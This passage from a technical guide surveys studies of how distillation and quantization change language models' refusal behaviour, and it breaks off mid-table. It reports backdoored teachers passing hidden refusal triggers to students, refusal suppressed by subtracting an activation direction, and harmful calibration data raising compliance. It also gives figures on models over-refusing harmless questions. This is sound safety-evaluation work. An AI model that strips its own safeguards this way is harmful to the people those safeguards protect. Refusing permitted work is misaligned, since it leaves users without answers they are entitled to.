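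One plausible reason is that the student learns to associate the template with complying, because every training example pairs the two. A developer can test this by running the same harmful requests with and without the training template.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also learn behaviour that a reader could not find in the training text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Students trained on the teachers' written output refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.19% for untrained students, so the backdoor did not transfer. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities refused 20.47% on average, and in one setting Qwen3-1.7B refused 69.0% and a Gemma model refused 85.5%.

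Knowledge related to particular benchmarks did pass to students through text, though, even when the text consisted only of numbers. Filtering a teacher's responses by topic can therefore still let other information through. The backdoor result also doesn't rule out ordinary refusals passing through text, since a student can copy any open refusals in the teacher responses it trains on.

Output probabilities seem to carry more of the teacher's behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour is good. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation check whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities, but not whether it also inherits traits such as refusal. It describes how to make a teacher less safe by a chosen amount. In many models, refusal corresponds to a single direction in the internal activations, and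 subtracting a multiple of that direction suppresses refusal without retraining. A developer could distil a normal teacher and a weakened one on the same harmless prompts, then compare how often the two students refuse.

### The June 2026 audit of reasoning models

Kini and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, between ten reasoning models and five instruction-tuned models matched by size and family. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning produced three of the reasoning models, RL produced three, and distillation produced the other four, which were all from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series.

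The audit covered six dimensions. For safety, the models received harmful requests. For toxicity, they continued 1,200 offensive passages. For stereotyping, they agreed or disagreed with prejudiced statements. For machine ethics, they judged whether actions were wrong. For robustness to unfamiliar data, they answered news questions from 2023 and from August to December 2025, after every model's training cutoff. For privacy, they received a prompt containing five people's personal details and a request for one person's. The table gives average percentages for each route.

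| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Supervised | RL | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.82 | 6.85 | 11.15 | 8.75 |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 |
| Accuracy on the ethics questions answered | 59.14 | 25.72 | 53.31 | 52.49 |
| Questions about events after the cutoff declined | 24.52 | 77.39 | 16.66 | 8.15 |
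| Personal data leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.36 | 82.72 | 13.98 | 5.12 |

The distilled models refused more of the questions they should have answered and fewer of those they should have declined. On the ethics questions, the refusal rate rose from 0.52% to 32.00%. Accuracy excludes refusals, so it understates the damage. If refusals are counted as wrong, the distilled models answered about 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for the four instruction-tuned models they were paired with.

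Some of those refusals may be formatting failures. The smallest supervised model "refused" every short ethics question, but it refused none when the prompt included five worked examples. That explanation fits the distilled models less well, because worked examples raised their average refusal rate to 56.7%. An auditor who sees the refusal rate jump like this should read some of the replies.

The distilled models declined to answer only 8.15% of questions about events after the cutoff, and the refusal rate fell in all four pairs. For the 14-billion-parameter student, it fell from 24.35% to 0.43%. Fewer than a quarter of that model's replies contained the correct answer, and about three quarters gave a wrong one.

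Privacy improved on average. After three examples of refusing to reveal personal data, leaks fell from 22.36% to 5.12%. After three examples of revealing it, they fell from 96.53% to 49.70%. But in the second setting, the distilled models explicitly refused only about 15% of requests, and over a third of their replies neither leaked the data nor refused, so some of the improvement may have come from confused answers. The 7-billion-parameter student also leaked more than its baseline in two of the three settings.

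The toxicity average is also misleading, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out and left it close to the baseline. With neutral instructions, toxicity rose by about 11 points in two students and fell by 17 and 5 points in the others. When the instructions encouraged toxic text, the Llama student's score rose from 8.08% to 50.06%.

### What the audit says about distillation

The audit's summary chart takes its safety scores from the distilled models, its stereotyping scores from the RL models, and its scores for the other four dimensions from the supervised models. It therefore shows privacy protection falling from 77.6% to 17.3%, which is the result for the supervised models, although the same measure rose to 94.9% with distillation.

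The routes also overlap. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the RL models, began as the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student, and their toxicity scores are almost the same (23.59% and 23.29%). The supervised models learned from demonstrations of reasoning, which is also distillation if another model wrote the demonstrations.

For anyone deciding whether to distil, the bigger problem is still the baseline. Each student is compared with an instruction-tuned model, rather than with a student trained using full compute or with the model it started from. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and no safety training is documented for either student. They may never have refused the requests that their baselines refuse. The audit also leaves out the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so it can't show which faults the students inherited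 and which arose in distillation.

Kini and colleagues suggest KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model as a warning sign, but it would not have revealed that the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had become less cautious about recent events. The share of those questions it declined was 13.48%, down from 29.13% for its instruction-tuned baseline. Yet its KL from that baseline on the same questions was 12.27, slightly less than the 13.35 between the baseline and the baseline's own base model. KL also adds up over a response, so long reasoning can produce a large figure even if the final answers hardly change.

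### Refusal that depends on the first sentence

An average refusal rate can hide how unstable a distilled model's refusals are. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. On some prompts, the answers from any one chain nearly always agreed, but different chains led to opposite outcomes.

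On 32 such prompts, the first sentence of the response often determined the outcome for the distilled Llama model, as in the identity-theft example above. The researchers tested each opening by having the model continue from it 15 times. The table shows the results for the identity-theft example, scored from 0 for refusal to 1 for a fully harmful answer. The Qwen model, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was given the same openings.

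| How the reasoning opened | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has asked a concerning question | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Someone is asking how to do this | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Working out how to educate someone about this | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Working out how someone could do this | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Working out how someone might do this | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two students started from different base models, so they may have learned the link between these openings and refusal from their shared teacher. The link could also be common among models that treat a request as a problem to solve. The experiment used only prompts on which the reasoning decided the outcome, so it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

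Some distilled models refuse harmful requests more often than the R1 students do. *ThinkSafe* reports that Qwen3-8B, which was distilled using both teacher-written responses and its own rollouts, gave harmful answers to 4.5% of StrongReject prompts, compared with 54.0% for the R1-distilled Llama model of the same size. The two models also differ in base model, teacher and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of distillation.

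### When safe answers made students less safe

A developer whose student model lacks refusals might distil some from a safer model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* and found that it can make the student less safe. OpenAI's o1-mini answered about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, and the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune three students on the answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, in ten languages that only partly overlapped with the first ten. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the students.

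| Student | Before | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across several random seeds, but Llama's was not statistically significant. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Training all of Gemma's weights gave a similar result (19.8%), so LoRA was not the cause.

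The researchers attribute much of the safety loss to "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the harmful subject in detail, for example by working through an unsafe role-play without revealing anything dangerous. A language model acting as judge classed 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. When the researchers trained on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before the training, but Gemma still became less safe. A small student may learn from boundary answers to discuss harmful subjects without learning what the teacher leaves out.

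The filtering result is encouraging but preliminary, because the filtered dataset was also smaller and the study did not compare it with a random subset of the same size. All the training prompts were harmful, so the students could have improved by refusing more requests of every kind, and the study did not measure over-refusal.

Developers would have had some warning in this case from a headline benchmark, GSM8K, on which accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen. Filtering restored little or none of the lost accuracy, so a developer who tracked only mathematics would have seen almost no difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions, even though Llama gave unsafe answers more than twice as often without the filter.

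### Safety data the student writes itself

The *ThinkSafe* method, described earlier, trains a student on its own filtered refusals, which stay close to what it would write anyway. The student writes these refusals when given an instruction to refuse, but the instruction is left out during training. It answers harmless prompts normally.

*ThinkSafe* includes comparisons with two safety datasets written by larger models. SafeChain contains reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, and STAR-1 contains 1,000 selected examples in which a larger model reasons about safety policies. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

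| Student and safety data | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none added | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, none added | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

Fine-tuning on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe while its reasoning score rose. On one benchmark, StrongReject, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. The same data made the R1-distilled Llama model somewhat safer, perhaps because that model was less safe to begin with and had already learned from the same teacher.

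STAR-1 shows most clearly here that distillation from a larger model can improve robustness. It cut the Llama student's harmful answers from 52.0% to 14.1%, a better result than ThinkSafe's, but over-refusal rose to 12.0% and reasoning fell by about three points. A developer who cares most about jailbreaks might reasonably accept those drawbacks.

The refusal instruction matters more than which model writes the data. *ThinkSafe* reports a "safety average" that combines the three harmful-answer rates with over-refusal, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 before training and 29.4 after training on SafeChain. Training it on its own responses to the same prompts gave 21.3 when those responses were generated without the instruction and 4.5 when they were generated with it. In the version without the instruction, the researchers kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A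 prompt the student answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of passing, so this filter also removed most of the hardest prompts.

Removing the reasoning from the refusals, leaving only the final answer, raised the R1-distilled Llama model's safety average from 19.1 to 33.7. Because a student's first sentence can decide the outcome, it probably needs examples of how to begin thinking about a harmful request, though these may not be enough on their own. SafePath, which trains only the opening, barely reduced this student's rate of harmful answers (from 52.0% to 49.7%), despite the large drop Yang and colleagues found on another test.

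ThinkSafe is also fast, taking 3.05 hours to generate the data and train Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO with a safety reward took 21.3 hours and had a worse safety average (37.0, compared with ThinkSafe's 29.7, where lower is better) but slightly better reasoning. On-policy distillation from the same model with the refusal instruction took 37.2 hours and did about as well on safety (28.9).

These results call for caution for two reasons. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and graded the harmful answers, so the student may have learned what that guard accepts. The method also needs a student that can already recognize harm when told to look for it. It worked less well on the R1-distilled models and might fail on a base model.

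### On-policy distillation limited to safety tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also builds the teacher from the student, but by changing the student's activations. It adds the refusal direction at every position, so the teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests. A student that copied this teacher completely would do the same, so *SafeSteer* restricts what the student learns.

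They first have the steered teacher refuse harmless prompts and record which tokens it makes much more probable than the original model does. The 50 tokens recorded most often form the safety set. The student then writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training minimizes the reverse KL over those 50 tokens only. The table gives the average attack success rate on seven safety tests and the average score on five general tests, before and after this training.

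| Model | Attack success | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.68 → 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59 → 1.48 | 68.90 → 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.61 → 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.64 → 63.18 |

The gains are clear for the Qwen models and small for the Llama ones. Restricting the penalty to certain tokens protected other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 44.9 on mathematics and coding with the restricted penalty, compared with 41.1 when the penalty applied to the whole vocabulary.

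Choosing the wrong tokens can make the trained model much less safe. In one test, when the researchers selected tokens using text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, the set filled up with line breaks. The trained model then inserted blank paragraphs instead of refusing, and its attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. The length of the sampled refusals also affects which words the method selects. Using only the first token yields words such as "Sorry", while using seven also yields words from the explanation for the refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

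None of the seven safety tests measures over-refusal, which is a risk when the teacher refuses everything. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score on AlpacaEval, which consists of ordinary requests, fell by two points even though the general average rose. All four models were instruction-tuned and already refused most harmful requests, so SafeSteer remains untested as a repair for a distilled reasoning model. It might work less well there, because refusal in reasoning models seems harder to separate from other abilities. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from reasoning models, compliance with harmful requests rose less reliably than in chat models, and performance on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%.

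### Choosing the teacher, prompts and method

The developer should run the safety tests on the teacher before generating any data. If the teacher and student fail on the same requests, the developer needs a better teacher or a filter. If only the student fails, the likely cause is the prompts or the method. Accuracy is a poor guide to which teacher is safest. The theoretical model in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the teacher's ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones matters more. The teacher also has to suit the student. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it was trained on safety data written by a similarly sized R1-distilled model.

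The prompts should cover the same categories as a regenerated dataset, including questions the student can't answer. If the teacher can answer those questions, its answers are bad training data, because copying them teaches the student to guess. Checking the student's own answers against the facts shows which questions it should decline.

Training on the teacher's written responses is the cautious choice when the developer doesn't fully trust the teacher, because people and filters can inspect them. Training on its output probabilities is reasonable if the teacher has passed thorough safety tests. A student that already refuses most harmful requests can write its own responses for the safety data when instructed to refuse. A student built from a base model probably needs refusals from a teacher or a separate stage of safety training.

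A small-scale comparison of distillation with full post-training requires two copies of the same base model, one distilled from the stronger model and the other given its own RL and safety training. The table lists signs to look for in the distilled model. These signs suggest likely causes but don't prove them.

| Sign in the tests | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The student answers harmful requests that the teacher refuses | Few refusals of that kind in the training data | Count refusals in each category of prompt |
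| Jailbreak success rises after training on safe answers | Detailed answers close to the boundary | Retrain on simple refusals, and on a random subset of the same size |
| The student declines fewer questions about recent events but gets no more of them right | It copied the teacher's confidence without the knowledge | Test questions from after the student's cutoff |
| Refusal of harmless questions rises while accuracy looks normal | Accuracy leaves out the refused questions | Count refusals as wrong, and read a sample |
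| Repeated attempts at one prompt end in both refusal and compliance | The opening of the reasoning decides the outcome | Sample each prompt several times and compare the first sentences |
| The student refuses or complies oddly on topics missing from the data | A trait that came through the teacher's probabilities | Train a second student on written responses only |
| A repair looks much weaker under another grader | The student learned what the filter accepts | Grade with a model that did not filter the data |

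## Quantizing the finished model

Quantization compresses the model after training, and for a model with 7 billion parameters it can take less than half an hour on one processor. Because the full-precision model is always available for comparison, researchers have measured the effect on refusal far more often for quantization than for the other shortcuts. Their results range from almost no change to the loss of most refusals, depending on the model, the format and the number of bits.

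### Rounding a group of weights

A quantizer splits the weights into small groups and stores each weight as a whole number, with one scale for the whole group. To recover an approximate weight, the inference engine multiplies the whole number by the scale. Four bits can represent 16 different numbers. A common scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7 and sets the scale so that the largest weight in the group becomes 7 or −7:

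scale = largest absolute weight / 7

stored number = weight / scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

The table shows an invented group of eight weights. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10. The last column shows the result if the 0.70 were in another group. The largest remaining weight would then be 0.28, and the scale would be 0.04.

| Original weight | Recovered weight, scale 0.10 | Recovered weight, scale 0.04 |
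|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | – |

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for the other seven. Two of them become zero, and their average error is 0.026, compared with 0.006 when the large weight is elsewhere.

Smaller groups limit the damage from such outliers but take more space. Many formats store an offset as well as a scale for each group, so that the range doesn't have to be centred on zero. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight in groups of 64 and a full bit in groups of 32. Four-bit weights then take 4.5 or 5.0 bits each, which matches the figures that *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) lists for two "4-bit" formats. At 4.5 bits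 per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes.

### What GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF try to preserve

Rounding each weight to the nearest value ignores how the model uses that weight. GPTQ and AWQ, two common 4-bit methods, therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and use the results to keep each layer's output close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the layer's output before and after rounding.

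GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. Suppose two weights are both 0.13 and the scale is 0.10. Their inputs are always equal in the calibration data, so only the sum of the weights, 0.26, matters. Plain rounding gives 0.10 twice, a sum of 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.10, adds the missing 0.03 to the second to make 0.16, and rounds that to 0.20. The sum is 0.30, so the error falls from 0.06 to 0.04.

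AWQ rounds weights more finely if they multiply large inputs. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. Without rounding, this would not change the output. For example, rounding a weight of 0.13 to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.10, an error of 0.03. Doubling the weight first gives 0.26, which rounds to 0.30. Because the input is halved, the weight then counts as 0.15, an error of 0.02.

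GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Quantized versions have names such as Q4_K_M and Q8_0, where the digit after the "Q" is roughly the number of bits used for most weights. The "K" formats divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, and the "M" versions use extra bits for parts of the network where rounding does more damage. Quantizing to these formats doesn't require calibration data, although users can supply some.

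These methods do not account for refusal. The calibration data is usually a small sample of ordinary writing. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 128 samples from WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles and so contains no conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In the GPTQ example, suppose a harmful request activates only the second input. Plain rounding would have left an error of 0.03 on that input's weight, but GPTQ left an error of 0.07 because it relied on the two inputs being equal.

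Wee and colleagues also showed that improving the usual quantization targets doesn't necessarily improve safety. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B four times, changing only what the quantizer minimized, and scored each version on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The full-precision model scored 62.6. The version with the lowest squared error scored 57.2, the lowest of the four. The version with the best perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, scored 58.0, and the one with the best general knowledge scored 57.5. The fourth version, designed to preserve safety training, scored 60.1, with slightly worse perplexity than the other three.

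### Quantizing after training, during training and during use

Engineers call the methods above "post-training quantization", where "post-training" means after all training has finished. Some methods round only the weights. Others also round the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Rounding both saves more time but degrades the model more. Wee and colleagues rounded both to 4 bits.

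Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so the weights can settle on values that work well after rounding. It needs training data and more compute. There is only weak evidence that it preserves refusal better. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with four methods and measured how often each version complied with harmful instructions. The original model complied with 0.3% of them. The table gives the percentages after quantization, with ordinary chat data used for the methods that needed data.

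| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (after training) | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| AQLM (after training, with fine-tuning) | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| LLM-QAT (during training) | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA (trains added weights on a quantized model) | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |

LLM-QAT did only slightly better than the two methods that quantize after training at 4 bits and below, and it did worse than AWQ at 8 bits. QLoRA was by far the worst, but its rates at 8 and 4 bits were almost the same, which suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the harm at those precisions. The comparison can't confirm this because its baseline is the original model rather than a full-precision model fine-tuned on the same data.

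The data used for quantization can greatly affect a model's safety. When Chen and colleagues quantized a model to 4 bits with AQLM, using ten harmful instructions with harmful answers instead of ordinary chat raised the compliance rate from 18.5% to 77.4%. An auditor should therefore ask what text the quantizer used, even if it was only a few examples.

Key-value cache quantization compresses the stored state of the conversation, not the weights. For every token so far, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to generate the next token. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. Cache precision is a setting in the inference engine, so an operator can change it without changing the model file that the developer tested.

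### The 51-case audit

Kadadekar tested whether stable quality scores justify skipping safety tests on a quantized model. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, six of them baselines and 45 compressed builds. The six models come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and have about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The compressed builds include GGUF versions from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits.

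Each build answered about 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality measures were BERTScore (similarity in meaning to a reference answer), ROUGE-L (similarity in wording) and a coherence score. The safety prompts covered refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. The baseline was the 16-bit version or, if that wasn't available, the most precise version tested.

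Kadadekar defines a hidden-danger case as a build whose quality is at most 2 points below the baseline but whose refusal is at least 10 points below it. In a near-hidden case, quality may fall by up to 5 points. There were nine hidden-danger cases and one near-hidden case, shown here with changes in points.

| Model | Format | Quality (BERTScore) | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
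| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden-danger cases. In the two Qwen2.5 1.5B builds, quality collapsed along with refusal, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

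An attentive developer might have questioned the most extreme cases. Rounding shouldn't improve a model, so a rise of 8 points in BERTScore is a sign that its responses have changed a lot. If the definition required quality to stay within 2 points in either direction, five cases would remain, with refusal down by 12 to 23 points. That is still a serious loss, and a developer could not have detected it from the quality score.

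GGUF builds at Q4_K_M and above changed much less. The next table gives the largest change in refusal in either direction, as measured by the audit's grading model, and the number of builds Kadadekar rejected after all the safety checks.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal (points) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 1 |
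| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 | 5 |

The two tables measure refusal differently, and their results don't fully match. The list of hidden-danger cases includes a Q3_K_S build whose refusal fell by 13.64 points, but no build in that format changed by more than 8.18 points in the grading model's scores. The exact size of each drop is therefore uncertain, though both measures show the large AWQ and GPTQ losses.

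No quality score predicted safety consistently. In each of Kadadekar's 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Measurements inside the models were no better at identifying the dangerous builds. The refusal direction in the activations was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had stopped refusing. *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that 4-bit versions of Gemma-9B and Qwen-8B used nearly the same layers for safety-related signals as the originals.

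A simpler behavioural check did better. Dangerous builds tended to lose stock refusal openings and start replies in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all ten cases in the first table and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same builds, so another developer would have to recalibrate the score before relying on it.

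The audit has other limits. No model had more than about 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens at 70 billion. Every safety prompt was a single turn in English. Language models graded the responses, with no human labels. Gemma 3 12B was the main grader, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses. The two graders agreed on 89.9% of these, and using Claude's labels left all ten cases in the same category. The graders agreed on only 73.8% of the truthfulness responses, so the audit is weaker evidence about honesty than about refusal.

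### Audits that found smaller or mixed effects

Other audits have found smaller losses, and some have found that quantized models refuse more. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,067 difficult safety prompts. AWQ and QUIK round weights one at a time, but QUIK leaves the most important ones unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM replace several weights at once with an entry from a shared list. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, judged by a language model that agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

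| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Human labeling also showed that QUIK did little harm to Llama, with unsafe responses rising from 7.4% to 7.8%, compared with 13.5% for 2-bit QuIP#. The number of bits did not reliably predict safety, since 2-bit AQLM was safer than 4-bit QuIP# on Llama.

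Kharinaev and colleagues also tested whether the models could answer factual questions from a set of documents, some of them irrelevant. With QUIK, the share of Mistral's responses that contained the correct answer fell from 71.8% to 51.9%. A score for how consistent the responses were with the source document barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.537, so a developer who relied on that score would have missed the drop in correct answers.

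Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that quantizing very small models to 4 bits modestly reduced refusal of harmful instructions on average. They tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 520 such instructions and used human labels to correct the automatic graders. At 4 bits, refusal fell from 63.6% to 60.0% and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. At 8 bits, refusal rose by about a point.

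Some individual models changed much more than those averages. On an automatic measure, the share of harmful instructions that SmolLM2-1.7B did not refuse rose by 18.5 points at 4 bits, while two other models refused slightly more than before. Average over-refusal rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Honesty results were also mixed. At 4 bits, no model's TruthfulQA score changed significantly in the initial evaluation. On a test of choosing correct answers over invented ones, three models improved significantly and three got worse.

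Abbas and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Prasad and Pal, which found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety in most models and that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, had a larger effect. Kaya found that 4-bit quantization shifted safety in opposite directions in two small models. Kaya also reports that Wu and colleagues studied 16 models and concluded that quantization shrinks the margins by which models make decisions. If so, the refusals most at risk are those where the full-precision model was already close to complying.

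*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also found that accuracy and refusal can change separately. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical questions better than any other model tested, but its refusal of harmful medical requests fell the most, by 17.8%. The study recommends 8-bit GPTQ for general use and testing 4-bit versions on each task.

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies report their results. Chen and colleagues' main table gives an attack success rate of 42.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after 4-bit AWQ. That figure comes from a jailbreak that changes the sampling settings, so it isn't comparable to the original model's 0.3%. Under the same settings, the full-precision model's rate was between 18.2% and 29.8%, and AWQ raised it by 4.5 to 17.3 points.

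The method and the particular build also matter. In Kadadekar's audit, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by more than 60 points with AWQ and GPTQ. Abbas and colleagues found that the same model's refusal rate on harmful instructions changed by only 0.4 points with NF4, another 4-bit format. The prompts and graders also differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large. Individual builds can also be defective. Kaya had to exclude a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because its ability to predict text had collapsed.

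Together, the audits support an 8-bit or Q4_K_M build as a reasonable starting point for models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They are not enough to approve any single 4-bit format for all models, and a good result with one model is weak evidence of how another will perform.

### The key-value cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights at 16 bits, rounded the cached keys and values, and counted how many of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions each model refused before the rounding but complied with afterward.

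With a 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3%. Gemma 2 9B was nearly unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. Larger models were often more resistant, but even the 72B Qwen model lost 98.4% at 2 bits.

Mistral is the worrying case for a developer who monitors only quality, because its perplexity rose by just 3%. Qwen's failure would have been obvious, because at 6 bits its perplexity was already 1,803 times as high as normal and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Qwen had broken down generally, so its lost refusals don't show that safety is especially fragile.

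The measure also counts lost refusals but not new ones. If a compressed model starts complying with 15 requests and refusing 15 others, its refusal rate stays the same, but this measure would count 15 lost refusals. Llama's low figure suggests that random changes add little, though Mistral's net loss could be smaller than 15.2%.

An 8-bit cache can weaken a model's refusals, depending on the number format. In vLLM, Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one version of FP8, 7.1% with a more precise version, and 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit values. FP8, which some developers use for RL rollouts, has fewer bits for precision because it uses some to cover a wide range of sizes.

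Xu and colleagues trace the losses to the problem in the worked example, where one large value makes rounding coarser for its neighbours. A key or value has many components, called channels, and a few have a much wider range than the rest. If the information the model needs to refuse is in the narrower channels, a scale set by the wide ones can erase it. To check this, the researchers found the layer where rounding reduced refusals the most and gave each channel in it a separate scale. This prevented all of the loss in Gemma's layer but only about half in Qwen's.

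The best repair therefore differs between models. Smaller groups, each with its own scale, worked for Gemma but left Qwen's loss at 88.2%. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen's cache at 16 bits worked much better. The table shows which repair the researchers' procedure chose for six of the models.

| Model and cache precision | Refusals lost | Repair | Lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
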